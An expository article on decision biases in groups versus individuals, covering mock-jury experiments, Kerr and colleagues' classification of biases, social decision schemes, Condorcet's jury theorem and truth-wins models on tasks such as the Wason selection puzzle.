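# Decision biases in groups compared with individuals

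## What counts as a bias, and what a group should be compared with

Psychologists have long compared the decisions of groups, such as juries, committees and company boards, with those people make alone. Some of this work concerns biases, which are systematic departures of judgments from a stated standard, such as a rule of law or a theorem of probability. Individuals show many biases, and the question here is whether a group that decides together shows a bias more strongly or more weakly than its members would have alone.

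Juries are a good first case because the law tells jurors to ignore a defendant's looks. MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, put 321 mock jurors through a simulated car-theft trial and varied the defendant's photograph. Before any discussion, 52.6% of the jurors voted to convict, and the defendant's looks made no reliable difference. The jurors then deliberated in 87 juries of two to four people, which convicted the attractive defendant 21% of the time and the unattractive one 38.6% of the time. They acquitted the attractive defendant in 60.5% of cases and the unattractive one in 34.1%, and the rest could not agree. So jurors who had shown no bias individually reached biased verdicts as groups. MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, contrasted this result with a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller,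 in which deliberation had removed similar biases.

### Bias, noise and coherence

Calling a judgment biased requires naming the standard it departs from. In *Bias in Judgment*, a theoretical comparison of individuals and groups, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) accept standards from formal theories, such as logic and probability, and from convention, such as the rules of evidence. They leave random error out of their analysis. Random variation between judgments of the same case is called noise, and there was a lot of it in MacCoun's trial. Of the 148 jurors he told to convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, 66 voted guilty and 82 voted not guilty.

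The distinction matters because averaging independent judgments reduces noise but not shared bias. Bang and Frith (2017) explain in *Making better decisions in groups* that when people make unbiased but noisy estimates independently, their errors tend to cancel in the average. If each person's estimate is the truth plus a bias that everyone shares plus an independent personal error with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* estimates keeps the whole bias, while the standard deviation of its random error falls to σ/√*n*. A group can therefore be more accurate than its members but just as biased. For example, if four people weigh a parcel on the same faulty scale, their average reading will vary less than a single reading, but it will still contain the scale's error.

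Accuracy is also different from coherence, which is the consistency of choices with one another. For choices under risk, the usual standard of coherence is expected-utility theory. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An option with a 40% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 4, so a coherent person turns it down for a sure outcome worth 5. The theory allows people any utilities, but it rules out patterns of choice that no set of utilities could produce, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or switching options when only their wording changes. A board could be coherent and still make bad decisions, for example by turning down every profitable venture out of extreme caution.

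MacCoun's jury study shows how a researcher can find a bias without knowing the right answer. The car theft was fictional, so there was no fact about who did it, but verdicts should not have varied with the defendant's photograph, and they did. Each jury saw only one photograph, so the inconsistency appears only when juries are compared with one another.

### Three ways to show a bias

Kerr and colleagues sort biases by how researchers demonstrate them, adapting a scheme by Hastie and Rasinski. They call the categories "sins" of imprecision, commission and omission.

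A sin of imprecision is a gap between judgments and a fixed standard. Suppose people must choose between losing $50 for certain and a coin flip that costs them $100 or nothing. The expected loss is the same, so if utility rises in step with money, unbiased judges should be indifferent and split evenly. Call that ideal distribution *I* = (0.5, 0.5) and the actual distribution of individual choices *p*. The size of the individual bias, *b*, is the length of the vector *p* − *I*. To use invented percentages, if 70% of individuals take the gamble, *b* is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. If 80% of groups take it, the group bias *B* is about 0.42. Relative bias is the difference, *RB* = *B* − *b*, here about 0.14, and a positive value means that groups are more biased. This measure depends heavily on the assumption about utility, because someone for whom the second $50 lost hurts less than the first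 has a coherent reason to gamble.

A sin of commission is the use of information that a judge should ignore. Researchers measure it by comparing judgments in two conditions that differ only in that information, so *b* is the distance between two observed distributions and they don't need to specify an ideal one. For example, when MacCoun varied the defendant's photograph, he found no reliable gap between conditions among individuals but a gap of about 18 percentage points in juries' conviction rates, so relative bias was positive. Researchers can also study the choice between losses this way, by describing the same outcomes as gains to half of the participants. Kerr and colleagues warn that the choice of method can change how groups and individuals compare.

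A sin of omission is the neglect of information that a judge should use. For example, people who read an essay and guess the writer's real opinion tend to disregard whether the writer chose the position or had it assigned. Good judgment would produce a large difference between these conditions, so the bias is the lack of a difference. Kerr and colleagues therefore reverse the subtraction, *RB* = *b* − *B*, so that positive values still mean "groups are worse". They concede that this treats more use of the information as always better. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, sometimes specifies exactly how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, and a judge can give it more weight than that.

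### What to compare the group with

"Better than individuals" is ambiguous until someone says which individuals. Take three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, who answer ten yes-or-no questions separately.

| Questions | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5–6 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 7–8 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
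| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 9 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Now suppose the three discuss the questions and get eight right as a group. That is better than their average member, who got seven, the same as a majority vote of their separate answers, and worse than Ana. A newspaper could report any of these comparisons as the main result.

The majority vote in the table is the answer of a nominal group, which is a set of people who work separately and whose answers are combined afterwards. The procedure for combining them, such as a vote or an average, is an aggregation rule. Three people who work together may do better than one person merely because there are three of them. Comparing them with a nominal group of three holds the number of people constant and so isolates the effect of interaction.

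In 1966 the social psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed another baseline, a group's potential productivity, which depends on the members' abilities and the demands of the task. In his model, actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process loss, which is what the group loses through poor coordination, low effort or other faults in how members work together. *Task performance*, a set of course notes from the University of Oregon, gives the main cases. If one good answer is enough, the group's potential is its best member's performance. If everyone must succeed, as when roped climbers move together, it is the worst member's performance. If contributions add up, it exceeds what any one person could do.

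A process loss calculated with Steiner's equation is only as definite as the estimate of the group's potential. If Ana could have proved her answer to question 9, the trio's potential was nine and it lost one point to bad process. If the question was a matter of opinion and she had no way to prove her answer, eight may have been the most anyone could expect, and the loss was zero. *Process gains in group decision making* describes an experiment in which the choice of estimate reversed the conclusion. Its groups faced problems whose solution depended on facts scattered among the members. The groups exceeded their potential when it was set at the members' average decision quality before discussion, but they fell short of the performance in a condition that the experimenters had designed to be free of dysfunctional group processes.

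For biases, the "best" member is the least biased one. *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality* distinguishes between a group being more rational than its average member and being more rational than its most rational member, which is much harder. Kerr and colleagues define relative bias by comparing groups with individuals in general, so a group can have a negative value, meaning it is less biased than individuals, and still be more biased than its least biased member.

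A nominal group isn't always a neutral baseline either. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* reports that larger nominal groups, in a range of up to 25 people, scored 0.72 standard deviations better than individuals on a general test of reasoning biases. But they scored 0.77 standard deviations worse on logic problems where people tend to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. The members of these groups never spoke to one another, and voting alone had increased the bias. A researcher who used them as the baseline could therefore conclude that discussion reduces this bias, when the baseline was just more biased than individuals are.

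### How groups have done against each baseline

Gayle Hill's 1982 review sorted decades of experiments by whether they compared the group with an individual, the most competent of several individuals, the pooled responses of several individuals, or a mathematical model of how well the group should perform. Hill found support for process loss and some evidence of process gain. The textbook chapter *Group deliberation* gives the review's rule of thumb that groups typically judge about as accurately as their second-best member.

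A 1938 experiment by Thorndike, described in the same chapter, suggests that discussion can correct some errors while introducing others. When most members had the right answer beforehand, the group got it right 79% of the time; when most had it wrong, the group still got it right 44% of the time. Overall, the groups were right 66% of the time, against 62% for a majority vote. Out of every hundred answers, discussion corrected roughly 17 that a vote would have got wrong and spoiled about 13 that a vote would have got right, leaving a net gain of about four.

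Researchers now call it weak synergy when a group beats its average member and strong synergy when it beats its best member (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*). The broadest test of both is in *The Task Space*, for which researchers assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks. They built nominal groups by drawing at random from the people who had worked alone. Interacting groups beat a random member of the nominal group in 93% of conditions and its best member in 26%. Depending on the task, they ranged from three times worse than the best member to 60% better. They outdid the best member at constructing words but had no advantage over anyone at judging the motion of random dots.

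A task's difficulty can also affect how groups compare with individuals. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) found that when assigning students to rooms under a set of constraints, groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex problems but not on simple ones. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the experiment, the groups' speed more than made up for their poorer solutions. In *The Task Space*, by contrast, rising complexity shrank the groups' advantage in a reaction game.

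The best member is thus the baseline that groups most often fail to match. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of language models also fell short of their best member, by 6.3% to 41.1%, on machine-learning benchmarks. Some aggregation rules can beat this baseline. Bang and Frith cite studies in which the majority view of dermatologists working independently was more accurate than the best dermatologist.

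These results all concern performance, mostly on tasks with a checkable answer, and they apply only partly to bias. A group can become more accurate by reducing random error while remaining just as biased.

### Why a bias can seem to vanish in groups

Testing groups takes more participants than testing individuals. Two hundred people provide 200 observations if they decide alone, but only 50 if they decide in groups of four. Suppose an irrelevant detail raises the share choosing an option from 50% to 65%, for individuals and groups alike. An experiment that splits 200 individuals between two conditions, with and without the detail, has about a 60% chance of a statistically significant result. With 50 groups, the chance drops to about 20%. If the experiment seems to favor groups, the most likely reason is that the bias reached significance only in individuals, even though it is the same size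 in both.

Kerr and colleagues point out that the direction of the error depends on the kind of bias. Low statistical power makes groups look better on sins of commission, where a null result counts as good judgment, and worse on sins of omission, where a null result is the bias. In one study they reviewed, the tests on individuals had 255 error degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent observations left over for estimating random variation), while the tests on groups had 30. The loss of power is smaller for numerical estimates, because a group's average is less noisy than one person's guess, but not for yes-or-no choices.

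For his dissertation, MacCoun told some jurors to convict on a preponderance of evidence, a weaker standard than reasonable doubt. They convicted more often than jurors given the reasonable-doubt standard (59.5% against 44.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant among juries. The smaller number of juries could explain this, even if deliberation did not make people neglect the judge's instructions. The test statistic for the 321 jurors was 7.1, and an equally large difference among 87 juries would have given about 1.9, well under the 3.8 needed for significance. It is better to estimate the difference between the individual and group biases directly, with its margin of error. Jury members should not be counted as separate observations after deliberation, because people who have just argued with one another are not independent. MacCoun averaged their ratings within each jury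 for that reason.

The effect of looks was statistically significant with 87 juries, at around the 3% level, but chance could still have played a part in a sample this small. In the four-person juries, 73 of 120 initial votes went against the unattractive defendant and 57 of 116 against the attractive one, so some of the gap in verdicts may have been there at the start. Juries of all sizes taken together started out more even. On a 22-point scale of guilt, their average ratings for the unattractive and attractive defendants were 12.28 and 12.19 before deliberation, and 11.82 and 9.47 afterwards.

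## How voting and majority pressure change a bias

In the article where they classified biases as sins of imprecision, commission and omission, Kerr and colleagues also reviewed studies that had measured the same bias in individuals and in groups. They found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases. They decided against pooling the results in a meta-analysis because the studies differed so much in tasks, group sizes and statistics.

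| Bias | Type | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | Commission | Mixed |
| Preferring different options depending on how the question is asked | Commission | Mixed |
| Keeping a belief after its evidence has been discredited | Commission | Less biased* |
| Giving weight to sunk costs | Commission | More biased* |
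| Using legally irrelevant facts in a verdict | Commission | Mixed, but more often more biased |
| Letting several charges in one trial affect one another | Commission | Mixed |
| Accepting a lawyer's spurious argument | Commission | More biased* |
| Thinking, after an event, that one knew it all along | Commission | Slightly less biased* |
| Neglecting how common something is to begin with | Omission | Mixed |
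| Explaining behavior by character and ignoring circumstances | Omission | Less biased |
| Ignoring how many other people acted the same way | Omission | Less biased* |
| Rating two events together as likelier than one of them alone | Imprecision | Mixed |
| Relying on a striking but uninformative feature | Imprecision | Possibly more biased* |
| Relying on whatever comes to mind easily | Imprecision | Possibly less biased* |
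| Overconfidence | Imprecision | Mixed |

*Only one study.

Kerr and colleagues found no general pattern. The most common result was amplification, a stronger bias in groups than in individuals, but the margin was too small to call it a rule. They were presumably counting studies rather than biases, because groups were less biased on five biases and more biased on three.

The number of studies behind each entry matters more. All seven biases with a single study have results that point in one direction, at least tentatively, while seven of the eight with several studies have mixed results. The single-study results may seem clear only because nobody had repeated the experiment.

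Sorting the studies by type of bias or by task didn't resolve the conflicts either, so Kerr and colleagues used a mathematical model of how members' opinions become one decision.

### From individual opinions to a group decision

The psychologist James Davis published the model in 1973. It centers on the social decision scheme, a table that gives the probability of each group decision for every initial split of opinion among members.

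Suppose *r* people must choose between two verdicts, and a proportion *p* of individuals would vote guilty on their own. If chance determines who joins which group, the probability that a group starts with exactly *k* guilty votes is

π(*k*) = [*r*! / (*k*! (*r* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*r* − *k*)

This is the binomial distribution. With more than two options, the multinomial distribution gives the probability of a split with *r*₁ votes for the first option, *r*₂ for the second and so on as [*r*! / (*r*₁! *r*₂! …)] × *p*₁^*r*₁ × *p*₂^*r*₂ × …, where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of individuals who favor each option. A 12-person jury with two possible verdicts can start with any of 13 splits, from 0 to 12 guilty votes.

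The next step is to specify what happens from each starting point. The matrix *D* has a row for every split and a column for every decision, and each row adds up to 1. If π is the list of probabilities of the splits, the distribution of group decisions is

*P* = π*D*

One multiplies the probability of each split by the probability that a group starting with that split will convict, then adds up the results. Here is the calculation for three-person groups when 60% of individuals favor conviction.

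| Initial votes (guilty–not guilty) | Probability of the split | Chance of conviction: majority | Proportional | Equiprobable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.216 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–1 | 0.432 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1–2 | 0.288 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0–3 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Groups that convict** | | **64.8%** | **60%** | **57.6%** |

All the groups in this table start from the same individual opinions. They convict at different rates only because they combine those opinions differently.

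### Four ways of combining opinions

Under the proportional scheme, a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the members. A group would behave this way if it adopted the view of one member picked at random. Kerr and colleagues knew of no task on which real groups behaved this way, but the scheme is a useful baseline because it reproduces individual choices exactly.

The majority scheme has the most experimental support. It describes groups well when they discuss attitudes, choose between bets or deliberate as juries. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin suggested that it applies generally to judgmental tasks, which have no answer that members can show to be correct. Under the equiprobable scheme, every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to be chosen. Researchers have found this pattern on a few unusual tasks, and it may occur when members care little about their opinions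 or a lot about harmony.

In an asymmetric scheme, one option is easier to defend than the other. Kerr and colleagues constructed a strongly asymmetric scheme favoring acquittal for 11-person groups. Under it, a group convicts 23% of the time when nine members initially vote guilty and 99% of the time when ten do. In the limiting case, called truth wins, a single advocate of the correct answer is enough. An asymmetric scheme reduces bias if the easily defended option is right and increases it if that option is wrong. Bias increased in this way when Tindale and colleagues asked groups to judge the probability of two events occurring together.

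The table below applies the four schemes to 11-person groups. The first row gives the share of groups that convict when 60% of individuals would. The other rows show how each scheme changes a bias that raises individuals' conviction rate by 10 percentage points.

| Individuals | Proportional | Majority | Equiprobable | Strongly asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% convict | 60% | 75% | 50% | 13% |
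| Bias from 45% to 55% | 10 points | 27 points | 0.1 points | 4 points |
| Bias from 5% to 15% | 10 points | 0.3 points | 20 points | 1 point |
| Bias from 85% to 95% | 10 points | 0.3 points | 20 points | 33 points |

Majority rule makes a group more likely than an individual to choose the popular option, for the same reason that large samples are more reliable than small ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 1,000 flips will almost always produce more heads than tails, even though a single flip often comes up tails. Kerr and colleagues give the example of the 1992 US presidential election, in which a lead of about 6 points in the popular vote became one of 37 points in the electoral college.

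### When a majority enlarges a bias

Suppose an irrelevant photograph raises the share of individuals who vote guilty from 45% to 55%. If an 11-person group convicts whenever at least six members start out in favor, it convicts 36.7% of the time without the photograph and 63.3% of the time with it. Majority rule has therefore turned a 10-point bias in individuals into a bias of about 27 points in the group.

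Now suppose the evidence is so weak that the photograph raises individual guilty votes from 5% to 15%. Groups of 11 still very rarely reach six guilty votes, so their conviction rate rises from almost zero to only 0.27%. The photograph affects individuals just as much, but it rarely changes which side has the majority.

Majority voting multiplies a very small bias by the slope of the majority curve. The slope is 6*p*(1 − *p*) for three members and 2,772*p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵ for 11. When individual opinion is evenly divided, the slopes are 1.5 and 2.7. The bias grows when the slope is above 1, which happens when *p* is between about 21% and 79% for three members and between about 29% and 71% for 11.

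Kerr and colleagues conclude that larger groups generally differ from individuals in the same direction as smaller groups, but by more. This holds near an even split, where a 10-point bias, from 45% to 55%, grows to 15 points with three members, 27 with 11 and about 69 with 101. It can fail elsewhere, as when a 10-point bias from 20% to 30% grows to 11 points with three members but shrinks to 7 with 11.

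### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same arithmetic underlies a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between a right answer and a wrong one, each has the same probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.6, the majority has a 75% chance of being right with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

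If each voter's chance of being right, *p*, is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter. With *p* = 0.4, it is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% of the time with 101. This happens even when voters decide independently, without copying or pressuring one another.

A bias can easily push *p*, the chance that an individual answers correctly, below one half, because it leads many people to make the same mistake. Kerr and colleagues use a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and the other with 15. People must say which hospital will have more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller one, because percentages vary more in small samples. If only 40% of individuals answer correctly, 11-person groups under majority rule will be right just 25% of the time.

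Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, tested what happens when voters misuse evidence. Extensions of Condorcet's theorem to people with different information usually assume that they follow Bayes' theorem. In two experiments, individuals departed from Bayes' theorem, and under some conditions more information made them less accurate. Majority rule combined their judgments effectively on some problems but did not reduce the bias on the hardest ones.

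According to the theorem, training that raises the share of individuals who answer correctly from 40% to 60% would also raise the share of 11-person groups that do so from 25% to 75%. Kerr and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people the principles of sound judgment, and note that most members, but not necessarily all, need to learn them.

### Why the definition of a bias can reverse the result

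Kerr and colleagues imagine an experiment on members of Gamblers Anonymous, who are inclined to take risks however a choice is worded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of them take a gamble when its outcomes are described as losses and 85% when the same outcomes are described as gains.

One researcher treats this as a sin of imprecision and compares the choices about losses with a standard of 50%, which represents indifference. Individuals are 45 percentage points from that standard. Under majority rule, almost every 11-person group takes the gamble, so groups are 50 points from it and look more biased.

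Another researcher treats the bias as a sin of commission and compares choices under the two descriptions of the gamble. The difference is 10 points for individuals and 0.3 points for groups, so groups look less biased. Both researchers use the same people, gamble and decision rule. They disagree because the gamblers' general taste for risk counts as part of the bias in one comparison and cancels out in the other.

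Even among sins of imprecision, the effect of majority rule depends on the standard. Suppose people predict which of two lamps will light. The first lights 75% of the time, and the researcher's debatable standard is that people should choose it equally often. If individuals choose it 60% of the time, groups of 11 under majority rule choose it 75% of the time and show no bias. If individuals choose it 80% of the time, these groups choose it 99% of the time, and the error grows from 5 percentage points to 24.

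### Testing the model on juries

Juries offer the best test because researchers already roughly know their decision scheme. An initial majority of two-thirds nearly always wins. Without a strong majority, criminal juries lean toward acquittal, and an analysis of many mock-jury experiments found that evenly split juries acquit about four times as often as they convict.

Kerr and colleagues attribute this leniency to legal norms that protect defendants, and so do not count it as a bias. MacCoun had tested that explanation in his car-theft experiment by giving some juries the weaker standard of proof, under which the leniency should disappear. Among evenly split juries that reached a verdict, five of six acquitted under the reasonable-doubt standard and two of four under the weaker one. The difference fits the explanation, but ten juries are far too few to show whether it is right.

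Kaplan and Miller's 1978 experiment seemed to show that deliberation removes bias. Mock jurors watched a reenacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defense lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously and the evidence was either strong or weak. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was obnoxious. After 12-person juries had talked for ten minutes, that effect was no longer significant, and the gap in judged guilt between the strong and weak cases had widened.

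Kaplan argued that jurors talk mostly about evidence, so the evidence comes to outweigh their irrelevant impressions. Kerr and colleagues gave a simpler explanation, that the evidence had made one version of the case strong and the other weak, and majority rule shrinks a bias when most jurors already favor the same verdict. The bias could therefore have shrunk without any improvement in the jurors' thinking.

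The fit is only approximate, however, because Kaplan and Miller measured ratings of guilt. After deliberation, the average ratings were about 15 and 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 21, some way from either end. MacCoun suggested that jurors may have been reluctant to use the ends of the scale, which would have left less room for a bias to show.

*Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan, 1999) later tested the two explanations more directly by studying prejudicial pretrial publicity in two versions of a case, one with a moderate conviction rate and one with an extreme rate. Juries were more biased than jurors in the moderate version and less biased in the extreme one, as the majority model had predicted. Kaplan's original account does not explain why deliberation would increase bias in the moderate version. These results are the strongest evidence for the majority model because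 the prediction came before the data.

Majority rule alone doesn't fit every jury study. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) exposed jurors to inadmissible evidence that favored one side or the other. The two conviction rates were 53% and 38% among individual jurors, and 39% and 21% among juries. The gap therefore grew from 15 points to 18. Simple majority rule would have widened it to 22 points even in groups of three. Kerr and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the juries' leniency, which lowers conviction rates and widens the range of cases in which juries show less bias than jurors.

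In an experiment by Hans and Doob (1976), which MacCoun describes, juries showed a much larger bias than majority rule can explain. Learning about a defendant's previous conviction raised the conviction rate from 40% to 45% among individual mock jurors, and from zero to 40% among juries. Majority rule in groups of 11 would have turned the 5-point difference into about 12 points. The juries also discussed the criminal record openly, and only 14 of their 71 comments about it suggested that it shouldn't count against the defendant. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's idea that discussion keeps to the proper evidence.

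Later research on pretrial publicity mostly agrees with the model's prediction for close cases. *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, a research summary from CONCEPT Professional Training, reports that deliberation tends to strengthen the bias or fail to reduce it.

### When the information changes the deliberation itself

So far, the biasing information has changed only members' initial opinions, not the scheme *D*. Kerr and colleagues call this Case 1. In Case 2, the information also changes *D*, so two groups with the same initial split can have different chances of convicting.

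MacCoun's four-person juries may be an example. Among those that began evenly split, all four that saw the attractive defendant acquitted him. Of the ten that saw the unattractive defendant, three acquitted, three convicted and four could not agree. MacCoun suggested in 1990 that the unattractive defendant had lost the benefit of the doubt that juries usually give.

His data allow a rough estimate of how much a change in *D* would have to explain. Applying the average scheme for all 59 four-person juries to each condition's starting splits gives expected conviction rates of 29% for the attractive defendant and 32% for the unattractive one. The actual rates were 21% and 40%, so the starting splits account for only about 3 points of the 19-point difference in convictions, but about 12 points of the 25-point difference in acquittals. The deliberations may have produced the rest, but it may also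 be due to chance, since MacCoun found no statistically significant difference between the two conditions' schemes.

Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) found a similar pattern with emotional pretrial publicity. Among six-person juries that started evenly split, those exposed to highly emotional publicity convicted six times, acquitted four times and failed to agree eight times. Those exposed to less emotional publicity never convicted, acquitted twice and failed to agree nine times. These numbers were also small, and the statistical evidence was marginal. McGuire and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in a framing experiment.

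The best evidence for Case 2 comes from sins of omission. If individuals completely ignore a useful fact, groups given that fact start with the same splits of opinion as groups without it, and an unchanging *D* must lead both to the same decisions. Case 1 therefore cannot explain how discussion would correct the omission.

Yet Wright and colleagues (1990) found such a correction. When individuals explained someone's behavior, they ignored whether many other people had acted the same way or, if anything, used that information slightly in the wrong direction. Groups used it properly, as did people who only read a transcript of another group's discussion or a list of arguments that individuals had written. A plausible explanation is that few people thought of the relevant argument on their own, but many accepted it once they heard or read it.

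### What the model leaves out

A social decision scheme is a matrix that summarizes a group's deliberation but doesn't explain it. The larger faction might win because the group takes a vote, because the minority gives in to pressure or because more members produce more arguments. All three causes can produce the same matrix, but they need different remedies. For example, a secret ballot might relieve the pressure, but it wouldn't add the arguments the minority lacks.

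Making predictions with the model also requires knowing *D* in advance. Kerr and colleagues call this requirement the biggest obstacle to applying the model to past experiments, because few researchers outside the study of juries had estimated *D*. A theorist who chooses *D* after seeing the results can explain amplification or reduction of a bias equally well.

The calculations also assume a choice between two options. On a numerical scale, the effect of majority pressure depends on how opinions are distributed, and if they are symmetric around their average, the average need not move at all. Kerr and colleagues further assume that all members of a group have seen the same biasing information. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* describes an experiment that mixed jurors with different exposure to publicity. Bias appeared to spread to jurors who had seen no publicity,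 but juries whose members had seen differently slanted publicity could reach less biased decisions than juries exposed to a single slant.

Estimating *D* requires many participants. To compare two schemes for 12-person juries, with ten juries per scheme for each of the 13 possible splits, a researcher would need 3,120 people. That would be enough only if every split were equally common, and some almost never occur. Only 14 of MacCoun's 59 four-person juries started evenly divided, and a change in the benefit of the doubt would be easiest to see in those juries.

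## Tasks on which one correct member can persuade the rest

Under the truth-wins scheme, a group finds the right answer if at least one member has it. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis described groups as likely to behave this way when the answer is demonstrable. Kerr and colleagues set out the four conditions that Laughlin and Ellis gave for this. Members must share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic, and have enough information to find the right one. Those who haven't found it must be able to recognize it when someone presents it. Those who have found it must have the ability, motivation and time to show that it is correct.

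Intellective tasks are those with a demonstrable answer. Laughlin placed them at one end of a range, with judgmental tasks at the other. A simple equation lies near the intellective end and a beauty contest near the judgmental end. Many tests of bias fall in between because their correct answers are hard to explain or accept.

### What one correct member is worth

Suppose each person has a probability *p* of solving a problem alone, independently of the others. The chance that nobody in a group of *r* people can solve it is (1 − *p*)^*r*, so under truth wins the group succeeds with probability

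1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*

If *p* is 0.3 and the group has four members, this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

A lone member may be right and still fail to convince anyone. Under a weaker rule, called "truth-supported wins", a correct member can persuade the group only if at least one other member also has the answer. The group then also fails when exactly one person has the answer, so its chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r* − *rp*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1). In the same example, that is 35%.

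| Individuals who are right | Four-person groups: truth wins | One supporter needed | Majority, ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 76% | 35% | 22% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% | 50% |

The need for a supporter matters most on hard problems. If fewer than about 23% of individuals know the answer, four-person groups that follow this rule do worse than individuals, even though two correct members can always persuade the others.

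*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared how well four-person groups and sets of four people working separately could infer a rule. The groups found correct hypotheses about as well as the second-best of the four individuals. The second-best person is right only when at least two people are, so the result fits the one-supporter rule. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting implausible hypotheses.

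Success rates like these don't show what members said to one another. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few researchers have directly observed groups at work, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions.

### Errors that discussion removes

The best-known example is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle from 1966. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other" by turning over as few cards as possible. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 2, but nothing behind the 2 could break it. Only about 10% of people solve the puzzle alone.

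Groups solve the Wason selection task far more often than individuals do. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, summarize three comparisons. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that about 9% of people solved it alone, compared with 70% in groups that discussed it. The individual and group figures were 9% and 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), and 20% and 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

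Moshman and Geil's groups did better than the truth-wins formula predicts. If 9% of individuals can solve the puzzle, a group would need 13 members to have a 70% chance of including one who can, and these groups were small. The formula assumes that a group can only adopt an answer that some member already had. But on this puzzle, one member might notice that the 7 matters and another that the 2 doesn't, and together they would have the solution. Moshman and Geil attributed the groups' success to this kind of joint reasoning rather than to imitation or pressure.

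Maciejovsky and Budescu also replaced discussion with auctions in which people bid against one another for combinations of cards. The bidders learned the solution about as well as people in ordinary groups, so they didn't need a cooperative colleague to explain it.

*Teams Make You Smarter* (Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues, 2010) used similar auctions to test whether people can still use what they learned in a group when they later work alone. Students bid alone or in pairs, and the correct two cards earned a dividend. Students in pairs shifted their bids to the correct cards faster. Everyone then tried new versions of the puzzle alone. After ten auctions, students who had failed at the start solved 56% of the new problems if they had bid in pairs and 28% if they had bid alone. After 30 auctions, the figures were 52% and 43%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Working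 in a pair seems to have sped up learning, and people who worked alone mostly caught up with practice.

Discussion also corrects a common mistake in betting. Suppose a ten-sided die has seven red sides and three green ones, and each correct prediction earns money. Many people bet on red about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. They can expect to be right on 58% of rolls (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas someone who always bets on red can expect to be right on 70%. By this standard, the 75% target in the earlier two-lamp example is itself a mistake.

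In an experiment at the University of New South Wales, 180 students placed 50 bets on such a die before seeing any rolls. A third of them started at once, a third had ten minutes to think alone, and a third formed 15 groups of four with ten minutes to talk. Eleven of the 15 groups (73%) bet on the more likely color at least 95% of the time, and none matched. Of the individuals, 35% bet that way and 35% matched. The extra time made no reliable difference to individuals, so time alone does not explain the groups' advantage.

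A second experiment, in Germany, showed people the result of each roll before their next bet. There, 67% of groups and 43% of individuals consistently backed the likelier color. In both experiments, the share of groups that did so fell between what the two rules for correct members would have given, which was 82% in the first and 89% in the second under truth wins, and 44% and 58% under the one-supporter rule. In the second experiment, seeing the best strategy lose on some rolls may have made it harder to defend.

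In the second experiment, 58% of group members said that their group had been unanimous, about a third said that the best proposal had won, and only one person described a majority vote. The reports of unanimity are doubtful, because 43% of individuals used the best strategy, and at that rate all four members of a group would have started with it only about 3% of the time. They had probably come to agree during the discussion and then remembered agreeing from the start.

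Kerr and colleagues cite two experiments from the early 1970s in which groups making predictions of this kind instead followed the equiprobable scheme, under which a correct member has no special power to persuade. The die may have made the argument easier, since everyone could count its sides.

### When the persuasive answer is wrong

"Truth wins" is slightly misleading, because the scheme depends on what members accept as correct. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a football team that can kick for a tie or try a riskier play for the win. Neither choice is logically better, but Laughlin and Earley found in 1982 that going for the win functioned like a demonstrably correct answer, apparently because people agreed that the point of sport is to win.

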